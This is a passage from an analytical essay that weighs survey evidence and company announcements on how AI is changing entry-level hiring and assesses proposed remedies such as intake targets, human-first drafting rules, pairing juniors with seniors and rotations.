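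In Strada's American survey, 46% of employers that had at least explored using AI reported an overall increase in entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% reported a decrease, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). A company that has tried AI may have hired more people because it had more orders, so the chamber goes too far when it says in a heading that AI is increasing entry-level hiring more than it is reducing it.

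The 46% and 13% are also shares of employers, and employers vary widely in size. If, out of 100 companies, 46 each hire one more junior than last year and 13 large ones each hire 10 fewer, total junior hiring falls by 84, even though more than three times as many companies increased hiring as cut it. The sample also makes junior hiring look stronger than it is, because it leaves out organisations that have stopped hiring entry-level employees. Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Research* (2026) describes it as 1,498 executives and senior talent leaders at US organisations that hire them.

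Survey answers also depend on who gives them. A chief executive may be thinking about next year's wage bill or what investors want to hear, while a head of human resources has to fill the vacancies and may have just spent months designing the new roles. Hiring plans are less reliable than reports of past hiring, because a company can change or postpone them.

### The choice between AI and a junior

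Rost and Stephany's German study avoids some of these problems because it gave managers a specific decision and asked about AI's effect separately from everything else. They sent a one-page questionnaire to 11,748 companies in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes media agencies and tax consultants. They received 1,435 usable replies, about 12%, in the summer of 2026. In an earlier round of the same survey, nearly three quarters of respondents were chief executives or board members, so the answers mostly come from people who can decide whom to hire.

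Rost and Stephany first asked how managers expected the availability of AI to affect their hiring over the next two years:

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Most managers expected AI to have no effect on their hiring, which is easy to miss in surveys that report only the share planning cuts. The researchers had predicted that managers would want more experienced people to supervise the AI, but managers expecting fewer experienced hires outnumbered those expecting more by over two to one. Overall, employers in this sample expect to hire somewhat fewer juniors and seniors, with juniors worse affected, and don't seem to be planning to replace one with the other. The figures exclude companies that said they generally don't need the kind of employee in question,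 so they could miss some that had already stopped hiring beginners.

In the experiment that followed, about half the managers considered standardised work, such as maintaining data or handling recurring customer enquiries. The others considered work that required judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. Beginners typically do both kinds of work. The managers rated how likely the company would be to use AI "instead of hiring an additional entry-level employee", from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

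On average, managers leaned slightly towards AI for standardised work (3.2, just above the midpoint) and slightly towards the junior for more complex work (about 2.7, a drop of 0.54 points). Many would presumably still choose AI for the complex work. The result helps explain why juniors are at risk. If managers wanted fewer beginners only because AI makes each one more productive, the type of work shouldn't have made much difference. It made a clear difference, which suggests that the tasks matter more than the worker's inexperience.

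This supports redesigning junior jobs around harder work, with one large reservation. The managers were told that the complex tasks were suitable for beginners, but a real employer has to decide whether a particular 22-year-old can do them, and may prefer somebody with three years' experience. Managers also wanted people to check AI's output on both kinds of task, rating the importance of human review at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised work and 0.15 points higher for complex work. That implies plenty of checking to do, but the managers weren't asked who should do it.

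Rost and Stephany also planned to ask early on how important beginners were to the company's talent pipeline, but they moved the question to after the experiment because they worried it would make managers think about the long term and answer differently. An interviewer for a project about future leaders can hardly avoid giving the same reminder, so employers may sound more committed to juniors in such interviews than they are when they set a budget.

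### Employers that say they are hiring more

Several large companies have announced increases in junior hiring. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that without entry-level hires, "the well simply dries up" in three to five years (IBM). An unnamed organisation in the joint report is hiring 25% more juniors for the same reason. LaMoreaux added that companies will have to rewrite every job, so IBM isn't promising more jobs in their old form.

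Index.vn's *IBM triples entry-level hiring in 2025 as AI reshapes onboarding* describes a plan to triple the intake, although its headline presents the increase as something that has already happened. There doesn't seem to be a published count of how many people IBM then hired. Tripling also means little without a starting figure, because an employer that had nearly stopped recruiting could triple its intake and still hire fewer people than it used to.

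McKinsey's announcement is also hard to check because accounts differ on what would grow. IBM's article mentions a 12% increase in McKinsey's North American hiring. Storyboard18's *McKinsey counters AI job fears with 12% graduate hiring boost in 2026* (2025) refers to graduate hiring in its headline, but its text, citing Reuters, describes a 12% larger North American workforce. McKinsey had 5,000 to 7,000 staff below partner level in the region. If it had 6,000, a 12% larger workforce would mean 720 more people. If it normally hired 1,000 people a year, 12% more hiring would mean 120 more recruits. Here too, there seems to be no published figure for the outcome.

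The IT services company Cognizant said in a March 2026 article for the Forum that it hired 25,000 graduates in 2025, while using AI widely, and expected to hire more in 2026. This is the strongest of the examples because it describes people already hired. However, the figure comes from the company itself, and without the previous year's figure it doesn't show an increase. The report's 25% case is even harder to verify, because Brown didn't name the employer in his interview or say how many people the 25% represents.

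Even if all these increases took place, they would show what some employers want, not where the market is going. Companies announce expansion more readily than cuts, and PwC's US plan became public only through a leak. The announcements may still influence other employers, because a personnel chief can more easily defend her graduate scheme if IBM and McKinsey are expanding theirs.

### What the Forum's advice would involve

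The Forum's main remedy is job redesign, but Beatove Moreale and Leliaert (2026) concede in *AI is transforming entry-level work* that there is "still no established playbook" for it. Beatove Moreale's company, Randstad, has made AI training compulsory for all employees and is defining the skills each job needs so that people can move between jobs more easily. She and Leliaert report no results for junior staff. The leaders who answered Humphries's question about eliminating entry-level jobs made the most specific suggestions.

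**Intake targets** are meant to keep jobs open to beginners. An employer that adopts AI also commits to hiring a minimum number of them, so that managers can't treat each vacancy as a separate saving. The employer gives up what it would have saved by not hiring them, which The National's *Hidden cost of replacing junior talent with AI* (2026) lists as salaries, training, onboarding and senior colleagues' time. Nobody seems to have tested such targets in a trial. A sensible target would start from the number of seniors the firm expects to need. If 85% of staff stay each year, a firm that wants 500 potential seniors in ten years has to recruit about 2,540 people now, and one that wants 400 has to recruit about 2,030. Few firms can confidently predict whether AI will leave them needing 500 or 400. A target also doesn't ensure that the recruits learn anything.

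**Working by hand first** is meant to ensure that juniors learn. Under what Hannah Calhoon of Indeed calls the "human first" rule, juniors research or draft something themselves before they may use AI to refine it. The employer loses much of the time AI would have saved on those tasks, and the rule is difficult to enforce. The evidence is mixed. Programmers in the Anthropic experiment learned more without AI, but in the Minnesota trial with law students, the closest thing to a test of the rule, those who had AI from the start did better.

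The technology company in Brown's interview instead teaches new coders the fundamentals before they start working with AI. This is easier to manage than a rule for every task, because the restriction ends once the coder has learned the basics. It would also suit beginners who know too little to recognise a bad answer, since using AI seems riskiest for them.

**Reviewing AI's output** gives juniors a job that AI creates. Calhoon wants them to act as editors who criticise and verify what the machine produces. Jennifer Kosar, AI assurance leader at PwC's US firm, said in 2025 that new recruits would become "reviewers and supervisors" almost at once. But reviewing is usually senior work because it takes experience to notice what is wrong or missing. In the patent trial, three months of drafting with AI left juniors on average no better at it. An employer that relies on juniors as reviewers therefore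 has to pay for a second check, at least at first. It could cheaply test whether they are improving by planting known errors in some documents and counting how many they catch.

**Pairing juniors with senior colleagues** is meant to replace what beginners used to learn by watching. In Calhoon's version, the two use AI together on a problem and focus on discussing strategy. This is probably the most promising of the suggestions, because the senior colleague can see how the junior thinks and correct a plausible mistake immediately. It is also one of the most time-consuming. A senior who spends four hours a week with each of two juniors gives up a fifth of a 40-hour week, and some seniors have less time than before. The Cognizant article cites reports that managers are overstretched because they are getting junior work that companies had expected AI to take over. The remote-work study suggests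 that sitting near colleagues helps, but it didn't test whether pairing people to work with AI teaches them more than ordinary supervision.

**Rotations** move juniors through several departments. Angie Kamath, a dean at New York University, recommends them along with apprenticeships and mentoring. They help if AI has left too little for a beginner to learn in any one department, and they show people how the parts of a business fit together. The main drawback is that each move makes the junior a novice again. If it takes a month to become useful in a new team, someone who changes team every three months spends four months of the year getting started, instead of one. Brown says PwC has moved towards a broader experience in the early years, and acknowledges that this also helps the firm put people where it needs them. No trial seems to have compared rotating juniors with others who stayed in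 one team and used the same AI tools. Breadth could be a handicap in work such as tax, where a specialist's value comes from knowing one subject very well.

Large employers could fill most of these gaps in the evidence themselves. PwC UK takes on about 1,300 people a year. It could randomly assign half of them to draft by hand first, or to work with a senior partner on AI-assisted tasks, and then test everyone without AI after a year. That trial would be far larger than the patent study, which had 24 juniors. The firm could also sell advice based on the results, rather than on its own opinion, to clients who ask how to train their graduates.
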